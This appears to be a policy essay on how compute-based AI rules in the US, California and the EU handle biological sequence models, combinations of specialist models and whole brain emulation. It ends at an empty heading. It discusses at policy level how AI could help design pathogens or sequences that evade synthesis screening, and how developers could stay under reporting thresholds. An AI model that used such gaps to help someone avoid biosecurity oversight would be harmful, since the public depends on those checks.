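Biological sequence models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. Given part of a sequence, they predict the rest, so a researcher can use them to design a new protein or estimate what a mutation will do. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the worry that someone could use them to design a pathogen or toxin, or to alter a dangerous sequence just enough that it no longer matches a list of prohibited ones.

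President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for biological models. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Both numbers were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them and keep the replacements up to date. The reporting duty was meant for "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as having broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. Few biological models fit that description, but the provisional rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, so companies apparently had to report on narrow models too.

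The thousandfold difference is less extreme than it looks, because these models take relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model from 2023, took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, close to what GPT-3 needed three years earlier. A single threshold of 10^26 operations would have been more than 100 times too high to cover even that model.

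The usual examples now are two later model families, ESM3 for proteins, from the company EvolutionaryScale, and Evo 2 for DNA, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) lists the training compute of the three largest models below. The figures for the two smaller ones use the usual approximation, six times parameters times tokens, and assume that the small ESM3 was trained on as much data as the large one.

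| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, small | 1.4 billion | 771 billion | 6.5 × 10^21 | 0.07 |
| Evo 2, 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3, large | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2, 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 |

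The largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would have been well above the order's compute threshold for biological models. The smaller Evo 2 is just below it, though rounding its parameter count up to the seven billion in its name would put it just above.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, write that even the small version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. That seems to be a slip, since Brixi and colleagues give this figure for the version with 98 billion parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion could not have used so many operations on that much data. The correction matters because anybody can download the small version, while EvolutionaryScale offers the larger ones only through its own servers, with safety filters. A threshold of 10^23 operations would therefore have covered the 98-billion-parameter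 version, which already had safeguards, but missed the small one, which had none.

The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI's example is Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on scientific text and some protein data. It probably fell outside the biological rule because most of its data was text. By mixing in enough ordinary text, a company could train a model with 10^25 operations on all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without having to report it.

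Compute may also be a poor indicator of how dangerous a biological model is. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls this an open question. It adds that many research groups in several countries make such tools, whereas only a few companies make leading language models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) lists among the main problems of regulating these tools that compute restrictions are ineffective for such small models.

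Evo 2 shows why training data may matter more than compute. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. When they tried to generate proteins of human viruses with the model, the results were effectively random. Evo 2 used the most compute of any model in the table, yet it is deliberately poor at the most worrying task. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might undo the protection. Such training could take so little compute that a compute threshold would hardly register it.

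### The rules that apply now

President Trump's revocation of the order removed the only compute threshold written specifically for biological models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, finds no federal law that gives an agency broad authority over AI in biology. A July 2026 White House policy restricts dangerous laboratory research, including work that began with a computer design, but prohibits purely computational research only when it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. A November policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and the sequences they order. That policy does not necessarily place any duty on the developer of an AI model.

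Congress has been considering the same step. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 that would make screening compulsory for gene synthesis companies.

Screening is more technology-neutral than any compute threshold because the supplier checks the sequence itself, whether its designer used Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. But it works only if the software recognises a dangerous sequence. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, AI could design harmful sequences that current screening tools would not detect. Screening therefore reduces the need for a rule on models but cannot replace one.

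The California, New York and Illinois laws do not cover Evo 2 either. Its largest version would need about 44 times as much training compute to reach their threshold of 10^26 operations. Even above that threshold, a model that only reads and writes DNA would have trouble meeting California's requirement of "generality of output".

In Europe, both large models exceed the 10^23 operations in the Commission's guidelines, but the criteria also include generating language, or images or video from text. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways the AI Office could still cover these models. It could decide that protein and DNA sequences are a kind of language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use the exception for models that unexpectedly display generality, on the grounds that ESM3 handles the sequence, structure and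 function of proteins.

Qureshi and colleagues think the present text supports the opposite reading. The stated reason for the guidelines' focus on language is that no other type of output confers such a wide range of capabilities, and their examples of models outside the definition include one trained to model physical systems. This reading seems better, since nobody can use a protein sequence to discuss or reason about other subjects.

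### Why a generality test misses dangerous specialists

The AI Act itself has this problem, not only the guidelines. The negotiators evidently had biological risk in mind, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among its criteria for designation. But the Commission can designate a model only if it already qualifies as a general-purpose AI model. It can therefore place a language model that also processes DNA in the upper level, but not a model that processes only DNA, even if the DNA-only model is much better at designing a virus.

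The Act regulates narrow AI only through its rules on uses, which work when the developer knows what the product is for. They work less well for dual-use scientific models. A protein model's stated purpose is to help design medicines and enzymes, but no company would list its dangerous use, which would be a crime committed by someone else.

Generality is a sensible filter for how widely risk spreads, because a model with a wider range can help more people and go wrong in more ways. It indicates little about how severe the worst case is in one field. Hopkins distinguishes models that could make biological attacks more common from models that could make an attack worse. The main risk from a chatbot is that it could make attacks more common by explaining laboratory methods to people who lack training. A specialist model may make an attack worse by helping an expert design a pathogen more transmissible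 than any in nature.

Researchers disagree about how much current specialist models add to the risk. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call this judgement subjective. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. An attacker would still have to turn a design into a working organism, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many AI designs may not be viable.

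*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, argues that restricting access to current tools is probably not appropriate, because the cost would be prohibitive for the academic groups that develop most of them and the government would first need detailed models of the threat. This is a good argument against copying the EU's full systemic-risk duties for every protein model, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to notify an authority and explain which data they left out.

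A law could drop the generality requirement for a short list of fields in which one capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. The executive order did roughly this for models trained with more than 10^23 operations on "primarily" biological sequence data. A better version would replace "primarily" with an absolute amount of biological data, so that adding text would not exempt a model, and would also cover later training on the genomes of dangerous viruses. The list would still need regular revision, because legislators can only name fields in which they already see the danger.

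### Four meanings of "expert"

Proposals to regulate "expert models" can easily go wrong because engineers use the word for four different things, which need different counting rules.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are parts of one network. A small component picks a few of them for each token, and all of them learn in the same training run. Despite the name, nobody usually assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Counting only the parameters in use, as Brixi and colleagues do, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting all of them would give:

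6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations lies between the two figures. The lower figure is correct for a law that counts operations, because inactive experts perform none.

A developer might train three copies of one base model, one on programming, one on mathematics and one on medicine, then merge them by averaging their parameters or joining them in a single network. Suppose the base took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and each copy took another 2.5 × 10^24, so that each specialist has a total of 6.5 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the merged model's total includes the computation used for all three specialists. If the base is counted once, that total is 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

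A router is a program, sometimes itself a small trained model, that reads each request and passes it to whichever model seems best suited. The user sees one product, but the underlying models stay separate and unchanged, so each model's training compute is still counted separately.

Expert systems are much older. Programmers encode human specialists' knowledge as facts and rules (if a patient has these symptoms, consider this disease), and an inference engine applies the rules to a new case. These systems have no training run, so their training compute is zero whatever they can do.

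Recital 12 of the AI Act says that the definition of an AI system should not cover software that only executes rules written by people, but it includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The two statements are hard to reconcile for expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote and also draw inferences. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition use inference as the test. They treat an early medical expert system as an AI system because it reasons from encoded knowledge to a diagnosis. They exclude a traditional chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, even though it may play better than any human.

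An expert system can therefore be an AI system under the Act without any training, and so be subject to the rules on uses, such as those for medical or hiring software. The duties for systemic risk apply to general-purpose AI models, and it is unclear whether a collection of hand-written rules counts as a "model". The question matters little in practice today, because nobody has written a general expert system. Still, European law already defines AI systems in a way that does not depend on training.

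### Drexler's argument for general ability without a general model

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known argument that no single model needs to be general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as one mind with its own goals and proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. A service performs a task, such as translating a text or testing a chip design. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) summarises a bounded service as one that delivers limited results with limited resources in limited time.

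In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI systems come from research and development, and that they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it too. Automated research then produces better tools for research, which speeds up the process. Eventually it can supply a service for nearly any task people want done, including developing new services. At that point the whole has general ability, although each service is still narrow. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" plays the same role in this framework as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence". The framework includes agents as one kind of product among others.

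Generality in this argument means the ability to acquire new abilities. A set of services that cannot design a bridge may, within a week, gain a new service that can. Under the AI Act, a model is general if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. No single service would meet that test, and the ability to produce new services would belong to a whole company or even an industry.

Language models are the obvious objection, because their generality came first, inside a single model, and the services came afterwards. Since 2019, the cheapest way to obtain many narrow services has been to train one model on broad data and then adapt it. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's review of his own report, concedes that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but maintains that his abstract account of how people develop and organise AI still fits quite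 well. Both claims are plausible, since companies do sell bounded services but build most of them on a few general models. The concession matters more to a legislator, because it means that a rule about general models has so far been able to identify them.

There is also an economic objection. Bounded services suit a manufacturer that knows which tasks it wants done, but someone who wants a machine to make money by any means, without supervision, will pay for an agent that chooses its own tasks. Drexler's framework can include such agents, but it can't rest on the assumption that developers will have little reason to build them.

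Coordinating the services is another difficulty. Much skilled work consists of deciding what to do next, or noticing that the chemist's answer conflicts with the engineer's. A component that can do this across many fields may itself have to be a general model. Drexler could reply that coordination can also be divided into smaller tasks. We can only find out whether this works in practice by examining real assembled systems, and a few now exist.

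### What assembled systems have done

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and were meant to be hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 72.9% of the puzzles on the organisers' non-public test. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2%. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built the system over several months with the help of AI tools.

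The system asks several models to solve each puzzle independently, up to 29 times. In some attempts the model treats the grids as text, in some it treats them as pictures, and in others it writes a program that performs the transformation. If the early attempts agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise, it uses three judges, which are also language models. Each judge reads every attempt with its full reasoning and chooses the two most convincing answers, giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The system submits the two answers with the highest totals as its two permitted guesses.

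Land wanted the judges to read the reasoning because, on hard puzzles, the most common answer is often wrong. On the public version of the test, which he scored himself, judging solved seven more cases than a majority vote would have and accounted for 13% of the total cost. Asking models to refine their earlier answers made the results worse because it made the attempts more alike.

This is good evidence that an assembly can do better than its parts. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, ran the non-public test itself, and the system used existing models instead of a new training run. But the result is not evidence for Drexler's stronger claim, because the parts, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, were among the most general models at the time. Some of the improvement also came from using more inference compute. The test consists of one kind of puzzle, so a higher score does not show that the assembly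 could do a wider range of tasks than its parts. On one puzzle that Land describes, all 29 attempts failed.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's workbench of the same name, in which a mathematician directs several AI agents that suggest ideas, search the literature, run computations, prove theorems and help develop theories. In May 2026 the workbench scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the highest result of any AI system evaluated by then. A mathematician who wrote problems for that tier explains in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the problems were meant for a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student, and that a sample problem is unintelligible even to mathematicians from other fields.

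The whole workbench scored 48%, so that figure alone does not show how much the arrangement of agents added to the underlying model. Assembled systems may often be ahead only until a stronger model makes the assembly unnecessary. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that people had expected AI to stay at or below 5% for years on the benchmark's three easier tiers, but it reached 10 to 25% within months. Even a few months can be a long time for a regulator if the ability is dangerous.

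The best example of combining true specialists among these systems comes from biology. Evo 2 can write DNA, but users cannot directly specify which parts of it should be open to the cell's machinery. Two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, predict that openness but cannot write DNA. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 propose pieces of 128 base pairs, scored them with the other two models, kept the best and continued from there. With 30 or more proposals at each step, the predicted pattern closely matched the intended one, and the researchers used wide and narrow open regions to write short messages in Morse code. Results were worse when they replaced Evo 2's proposals with random DNA. The scores are predictions by the same models that guided the design, so they do not show that the DNA would behave this way in a living cell.

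None of these specialists could have produced the designs alone, but the combination is still a biological tool and cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. The three cases suggest that combining general models produces a stronger general system, while combining specialists produces a more capable specialist. General ability from narrow parts alone remains a theoretical possibility. Hopkins describes a nearer danger that does not require general ability, in which one model proposes a viral genome and another predicts how virulent the virus would be.

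### Ten specialists below the line

Suppose a company trains ten specialist models from scratch, in fields such as law, programming and chemistry, using 3 × 10^24 operations for each. Each model is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but training all ten took three times that amount. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether they meet the threshold depends on how the company connects them.

| What the company does with the ten models | Operations that count | Above 10^25? |
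|---|---|---|
| Sells them separately | 3 × 10^24 for each | No |
| Puts a router in front of them and sells one assistant | 3 × 10^24 for each, plus a small count for the router if it is trained | No |
| Trains an eleventh model with 5 × 10^24 operations to use the ten as tools | 5 × 10^24 for the new model, 3 × 10^24 for each of the others | No |
| Uses them to teach one student model, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations | 2 × 10^24, plus the generation of any non-public training text | Probably not |
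| Merges their parameters into one model | At least 3 × 10^25 | Yes |

The router and the merged model might give a customer much the same answers, but only the merged model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system does not close this gap, because Article 3(66) requires such a system to be based on a general-purpose AI model. If all ten specialists are too narrow to count as general-purpose AI models, the assistant built from them is not a general-purpose AI system either, however many things it can do.

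The Commission could act more easily on the eleventh model. A model that understands requests from ten fields and decides which specialist to consult is probably general enough to be a general-purpose AI model. Annex XIII then allows the Commission to consider the tools the model can use, which include the ten specialists. The Commission could therefore designate the coordinating model based on what the whole system can do. This would still be a slow, individual decision, and it would not work if a simple router chose the specialist instead.

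California's law counts the operations used to train "a" foundation model, which seems to weigh even more against adding the ten together. But the law defines an AI model as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers how to generate outputs. A lawyer for the state could argue that the whole assistant is one such model, trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. The argument would make no difference here, because 3 × 10^25 is under a third of the state's threshold, but it would matter for a company with 34 such specialists, whose total of 1.02 × 10^26 would exceed it. The company would have a strong reply, that nobody trained the assistant as a whole.

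Besides its two thresholds for models, the revoked executive order required reports on any large computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whether the owner trained one model there or ten. Running at full speed, such a cluster could train all ten specialists in about three and a half days. But a smaller cluster could do the same work over a few months without being reported, and owning a large one does not show whether the models can work together.

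### When the parts have different makers

If ten companies made the ten specialists and an eleventh combined them, nobody would have to assess the systemic risks of the combination under the AI Act. The Act broadly defines the provider of a model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Each of the ten companies is therefore the provider of one unremarkable model. The eleventh is the provider of an AI system and has duties if the system's use is on the Act's high-risk list, but it does not become the provider of a general-purpose model because it has not trained or modified any model.

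The rules are less clear when a company merges other companies' models. The Commission's counting rule would attribute all of those models' computation to the merged model, but its one-third test for modifications would exempt the company, since merging takes almost no computation. The Commission would have to decide whether the merged model is a new model or a modification of ten old ones. Treating it as new fits the purpose of the counting rule better, since otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by buying the component models instead of training them.

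Placing the duty on the makers of the parts would often be unfair. The developer of a chemistry model cannot know that a customer will connect it to one model that plans experiments and another that operates a laboratory robot. If the chemistry model is published for download, its developer may never learn who the customer is. The assembler knows which parts it chose and can test the combined system, but it may be unable to correct a dangerous part or may lack the information to understand it. A sensible rule would make the assembler responsible for the combined system and require the makers to disclose test results and known hazards, much as the Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them.

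### What a rule on systems would have to say

A rule on AI systems must first define what counts as one system. The executive order defined an AI system as any software, hardware, application or tool "that operates in whole or in part using AI", which would now include most office software. Counting everything a system connects to would also be too broad, because an assistant that can search the web is connected to almost everything. A workable definition would cover the models and tools that one company selects and offers as a single service, including any that the service calls automatically.

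The trigger is harder to set, because the training compute of the parts is simple to add up but their abilities do not add up in the same way. Attaching a large speech-transcription model to a chatbot greatly increases the total but hardly increases the danger. Ten models trained from one base would count that base ten times unless the rule prevented it. Land's kind of system gains its advantage from repeated attempts and good judging, which add nothing to the total. The total could at most serve as a sign that a company should test its system. Whether the full duties apply would have to depend on what the system can do when its parts work together.

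The rule would also have to define when a changed system counts as new. Companies replace a model inside a product far more often than they train a new one, and a full assessment for every replacement would be too expensive. They could reassess when they add a new type of tool, such as access to a laboratory, or when a short set of standard tests shows a clear improvement.

A clause covering these points might read: "A person who offers a combination of AI models and tools as one service is the provider of that combination, regardless of who made its parts, and must assess it before release if the combination has capabilities that none of its parts has alone." The last condition would exempt most products from assessment, because they only add a new interface to an existing model. It would also create work, because the provider would have to test the parts as well as the combination.

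Lawmakers have so far preferred to regulate models rather than systems, for understandable reasons. There are far fewer capable models than products built with them. A model is a fixed file, so a company can test it once and be required to protect it from theft. Its developer is usually a large company that can afford this work. A system, by contrast, may exist for only a week and have no settled form. Models are therefore clearly cheaper to regulate, and outsiders can check them more easily.

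The case for regulating systems is that people are harmed by what a model does in combination with tools and other models, and testing the model alone may underestimate that harm. Rules for individual models can close much of this gap. A provider can test its model with the tools and repeated attempts that customers are likely to use, and the authority can refuse results from tests of the model alone. That would cover Land's system reasonably well, since OpenAI and Google could have run similar experiments on their own models before he did. It would not cover a system that combines ten narrow models whose developers have had no contact with each other.

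So a separate rule for systems would add most where the parts are specialists. In those cases, evidence of general ability is weakest, and evidence of specialised danger is somewhat better. The rule should probably begin with commercial services in a few hazardous fields, above all biology, because a rule for everyone who assembles models would be very difficult to enforce. Running Land's system on all 120 puzzles of the non-public test cost about $4,700, at the reported $38.99 per puzzle, and he has published the code. Anyone with a similar budget can build something comparable at home for private use, in which case there would be no provider to regulate.

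## Whole brain emulation: general ability without a training run

Apart from hand-written expert systems, every route described so far includes at least one trained model whose training compute an authority can count. Whole brain emulation might not include one. It would copy the structure of a particular person's brain into software, and a working copy would have that person's general abilities from the start. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, and nobody knows when or whether anyone will. But emulation is a good test of how far each legal definition depends on training, because its general ability would come from the copied brain rather than from computation the developer used to produce it.

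*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. Existing thresholds count the diary model's training compute as they would any other model's.

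### Scan, translate, simulate

Scanning a brain in enough detail for emulation destroys it. Researchers preserve the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope that can show single synapses, the connections between neurons. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete connectomes existed by 2025 only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest human piece is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and its first release included only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000.

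The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Imaging them all within ten years at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron and finds its synapses, and researchers then need equations for how every neuron responds to its inputs. Those equations are hard to write because electron microscope images show the wiring but little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm's 300 neurons since 1986, but their models still reproduce only a few behaviours, such as crawling. When one team stimulated worm neurons with light and measured the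 responses across 23,433 pairs, the signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted.

Recordings from a living brain would help fill in the missing values. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that this will never be possible in humans. A human emulation would therefore depend on inferring function from structure, which nobody can yet do reliably even in a worm.

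Simulation, the last step, means running the equations on a computer, ideally with a simulated body and surroundings. It has come closer to human scale than the other steps. Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They inferred its connections from MRI and similar scans, which are far too coarse to show individual neurons, and gave it 47.8 trillion synapses, less than half the lowest usual estimate for a human brain. They also tuned the network to match brain scans, so its later agreement with such scans is weak evidence that it works like a brain. The project showed that computers can simulate a network of this size, but it did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

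### Fly models and company claims

The best results so far come from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, taken from a connectome. They fitted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. They chose the value at which stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming.

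This is good evidence that wiring largely determines how those two circuits behave, but much weaker evidence about the whole fly. The model had no body and no spontaneous activity, and it left out most of the chemical signals that change how a brain responds from hour to hour. Shiu also helped write the 2025 report that calls these results encouraging, so its assessment is not independent.

Lappalainen and colleagues used a connectome to build a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They then trained it in the ordinary sense, adjusting synapse strengths and other values until it could detect motion in film clips. Shiu's model also began with the wiring of a real fly but was hardly trained.

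A connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system attracted wide attention in September 2026. It has about 166,700 neurons and is free to use (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). Hobbyists soon had models built from it playing video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He checked the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one that appeared to play a rhythm game conceded that it had learned a single track and could not play others.

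The start-up Eon Systems says it connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body and got several behaviours from it, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model came from Shiu's published work. Eon added the link to the body but had not released it when The Decoder wrote, so outsiders could not check it. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That would mean going from about 125,000 neurons to 70 million, and no mouse connectome exists.

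### The computation a human emulation would need

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the demand by multiplying the number of components, the operations each one needs per update, and the updates per second. For a spiking network, which records when each neuron fires but not the chemistry inside it, they use 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second. Their table gives the result as 10^18 operations a second, but these factors multiply to 10^19:

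10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 operations per second

Adding the currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron (electrophysiology) raises the estimate to 10^22. Adding the concentrations of the chemicals involved in metabolism raises it to 10^25, and modelling single molecules raises it to 10^43. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". AI Impacts (2015) repeats the three lower figures in a survey but says it had not investigated the question in detail, so this adds little support.

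The uncertainty is mostly about how much detail matters. In some systems, large-scale behaviour hardly depends on the small scale. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will calculate without following each electron. In others, such as turbulent fluids, small disturbances grow, so the details cannot be left out. Emulation depends on brains being more like computers in this respect. If there is no level below which detail can be ignored, emulation may be impossible in practice. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level to be somewhere between a spiking network and metabolism, a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS.

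Newer figures are lower for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second per neuron. Applying that rate to a human brain gives a crude estimate of about 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second. An investigation published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, instead examines how much computation would match the brain's performance on tasks. This may take less computation than an emulation because a system could match that performance without copying any brain.

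### The existing definitions, clause by clause

The table applies the current laws to an imaginary working emulation of an adult.

| Condition | Would the emulation meet it? |
|---|---|
| EU and California: infers from its input how to generate outputs | Probably |
| EU: displays significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks | Yes |
| EU guidelines: more than 10^23 training operations | Unclear, but an exception covers models that are general without them |
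| EU: high-impact capabilities | Doubtful for one emulation at human speed |
| EU: more than 10^25 operations, which creates the presumption | No, or undefined |
| EU: designation by the Commission | Possible |
| California: trained on a broad data set | Probably not |
| California: designed for generality of output | Arguable |
| California, New York and Illinois: more than 10^26 training operations | No, on the natural reading |

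An emulated doctor would reason to a diagnosis, like the early medical expert system that the Commission treats as AI, and it would be strange if the law covered only the expert system. A company could argue that an emulation does not "infer" because its software only applies fixed equations to each neuron, much as a weather program does to each parcel of air. That would make it resemble the traditional chess program that the Commission excludes. But the emulator's programmers would write the equations for neurons, not the rules by which the emulated person makes decisions.

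California's requirement that a model be trained is a greater obstacle. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares a brain scan to a neural network's weights, but a developer would get the scan from a microscope rather than by training. The state could reply that the original brain learned from a broad range of experience, and that the emulation inherits this training. At 10^18 operations a second, 30 years of life would come to about 9.5 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. But a living brain does not perform "integer or floating-point operations", and the company did not train it.

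The company's own count would probably not be exactly zero, because it would have to fit some values that the scan did not show. How large the count becomes depends on where it starts. A human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres has at least 10^21 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Suppose the software that traces the neurons uses 10,000 operations on each, a figure chosen only for illustration:

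10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 operations

The Commission's cumulative compute count might include the computation used to trace the neurons. The same emulation could have a count near zero or above the EU threshold, depending on whether officials include this image processing. Neither number would measure ability, since scanning a gifted engineer would take about as much computation as scanning a six-year-old.

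The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model works better because it mentions training only as an example. An emulated adult could speak, reason and learn new tasks, and a company could build it into many products. But the Act reserves the heavier duties for models that match the most advanced ones. An ordinary person, emulated at ordinary speed, would not match systems that answer expert questions in dozens of fields. The danger would come from running thousands of copies or running one very fast.

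The Commission could take this into account when deciding whether to designate the emulation. The three Annex XIII criteria that depend on how a model was made would be useless or misleading, but the other four would suit an emulation fairly well. Timing is the weakness, as with any designated model. These rules also wouldn't cover a laboratory emulation that never reached the market.

California has no equivalent power. Replacing "trained on a broad data set" with "produced by any method from a broad data set" would not help much, because the compute threshold would still exclude the emulation. The state would need a trigger that doesn't depend on training compute.

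### Counting the simulation instead

A legislator could count the operations that run an emulation. These operations might already count under existing law, because a faithful emulation would change its synapses as it learned, as a living brain does, and someone could argue that this is continuous training.

The table shows how long one emulation running at human speed would take to pass each threshold.

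| Estimate | Operations per second | Time to pass 10^25 | Time to pass 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse figures scaled up, low end | 2.6 × 10^16 | 12 years | 122 years |
| Spiking network, as printed in 2008 | 10^18 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Spiking network, recalculated | 10^19 | 12 days | 116 days |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Metabolism | 10^25 | 1 second | 10 seconds |

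The operation count measures running time multiplied by the level of detail. An emulation that passes 10^25 operations on its 116th day can do little more than it could on its first. If two companies emulate the same person equally well, the one with less efficient software reaches the threshold sooner. A company that stopped simulating unnecessary chemistry could extend the time to reach the threshold from seconds to months without changing how the emulation behaved.

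An operator could easily avoid a threshold that counts each copy of an emulation separately. At 10^18 operations a second, it could restart an emulation from a saved state every 100 days, and no run would reach 10^25. It could also run 1,000 copies for a month, which would produce 83 years of work while each copy used about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Adding all copies together would fix this, but the total would then measure how much emulation the company ran, multiplied by an arbitrary factor for how detailed the emulation was.

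The revoked US executive order came closer in one respect, because its rule on computing clusters limited operations per second instead of total operations. A cluster at the limit of 10^20 could run 100 emulations at 10^18 operations per second each, or one emulation at 100 times human speed, and both are relevant to risk. But it could not run one emulation in real time if emulation turned out to require modelling electrophysiology.

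### Hardware without a meaningful operation count

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and synapses in their circuits, and many compute only when a neuron fires. An ordinary program updates every synapse at every time step, even if nothing has happened there. With the 2008 figures, that is 10^18 synapse updates a second, each taking about ten arithmetic operations. Neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest. If the average across the brain is about one, a chip that responds only to firing would handle around 10^15 events a second for the same network, a thousand times fewer.

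Some neuromorphic circuits are analogue. An electric current represents a neuron's signal, and the physics of the circuit produces the result without any arithmetic. Such a chip could run the emulation with no floating-point or integer operations. A law could have officials convert the chip's activity into the number of operations an ordinary computer would need, but that number would depend on which program they used for comparison.

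Sandberg and Bostrom suggest synaptic updates per second as a useful measure of large simulations. This suits neuromorphic hardware better than counting arithmetic operations does, though the figure still depends on whether a chip updates every synapse or waits for activity. It would also be higher for a busy brain than for a resting one.

### Criteria for emulations

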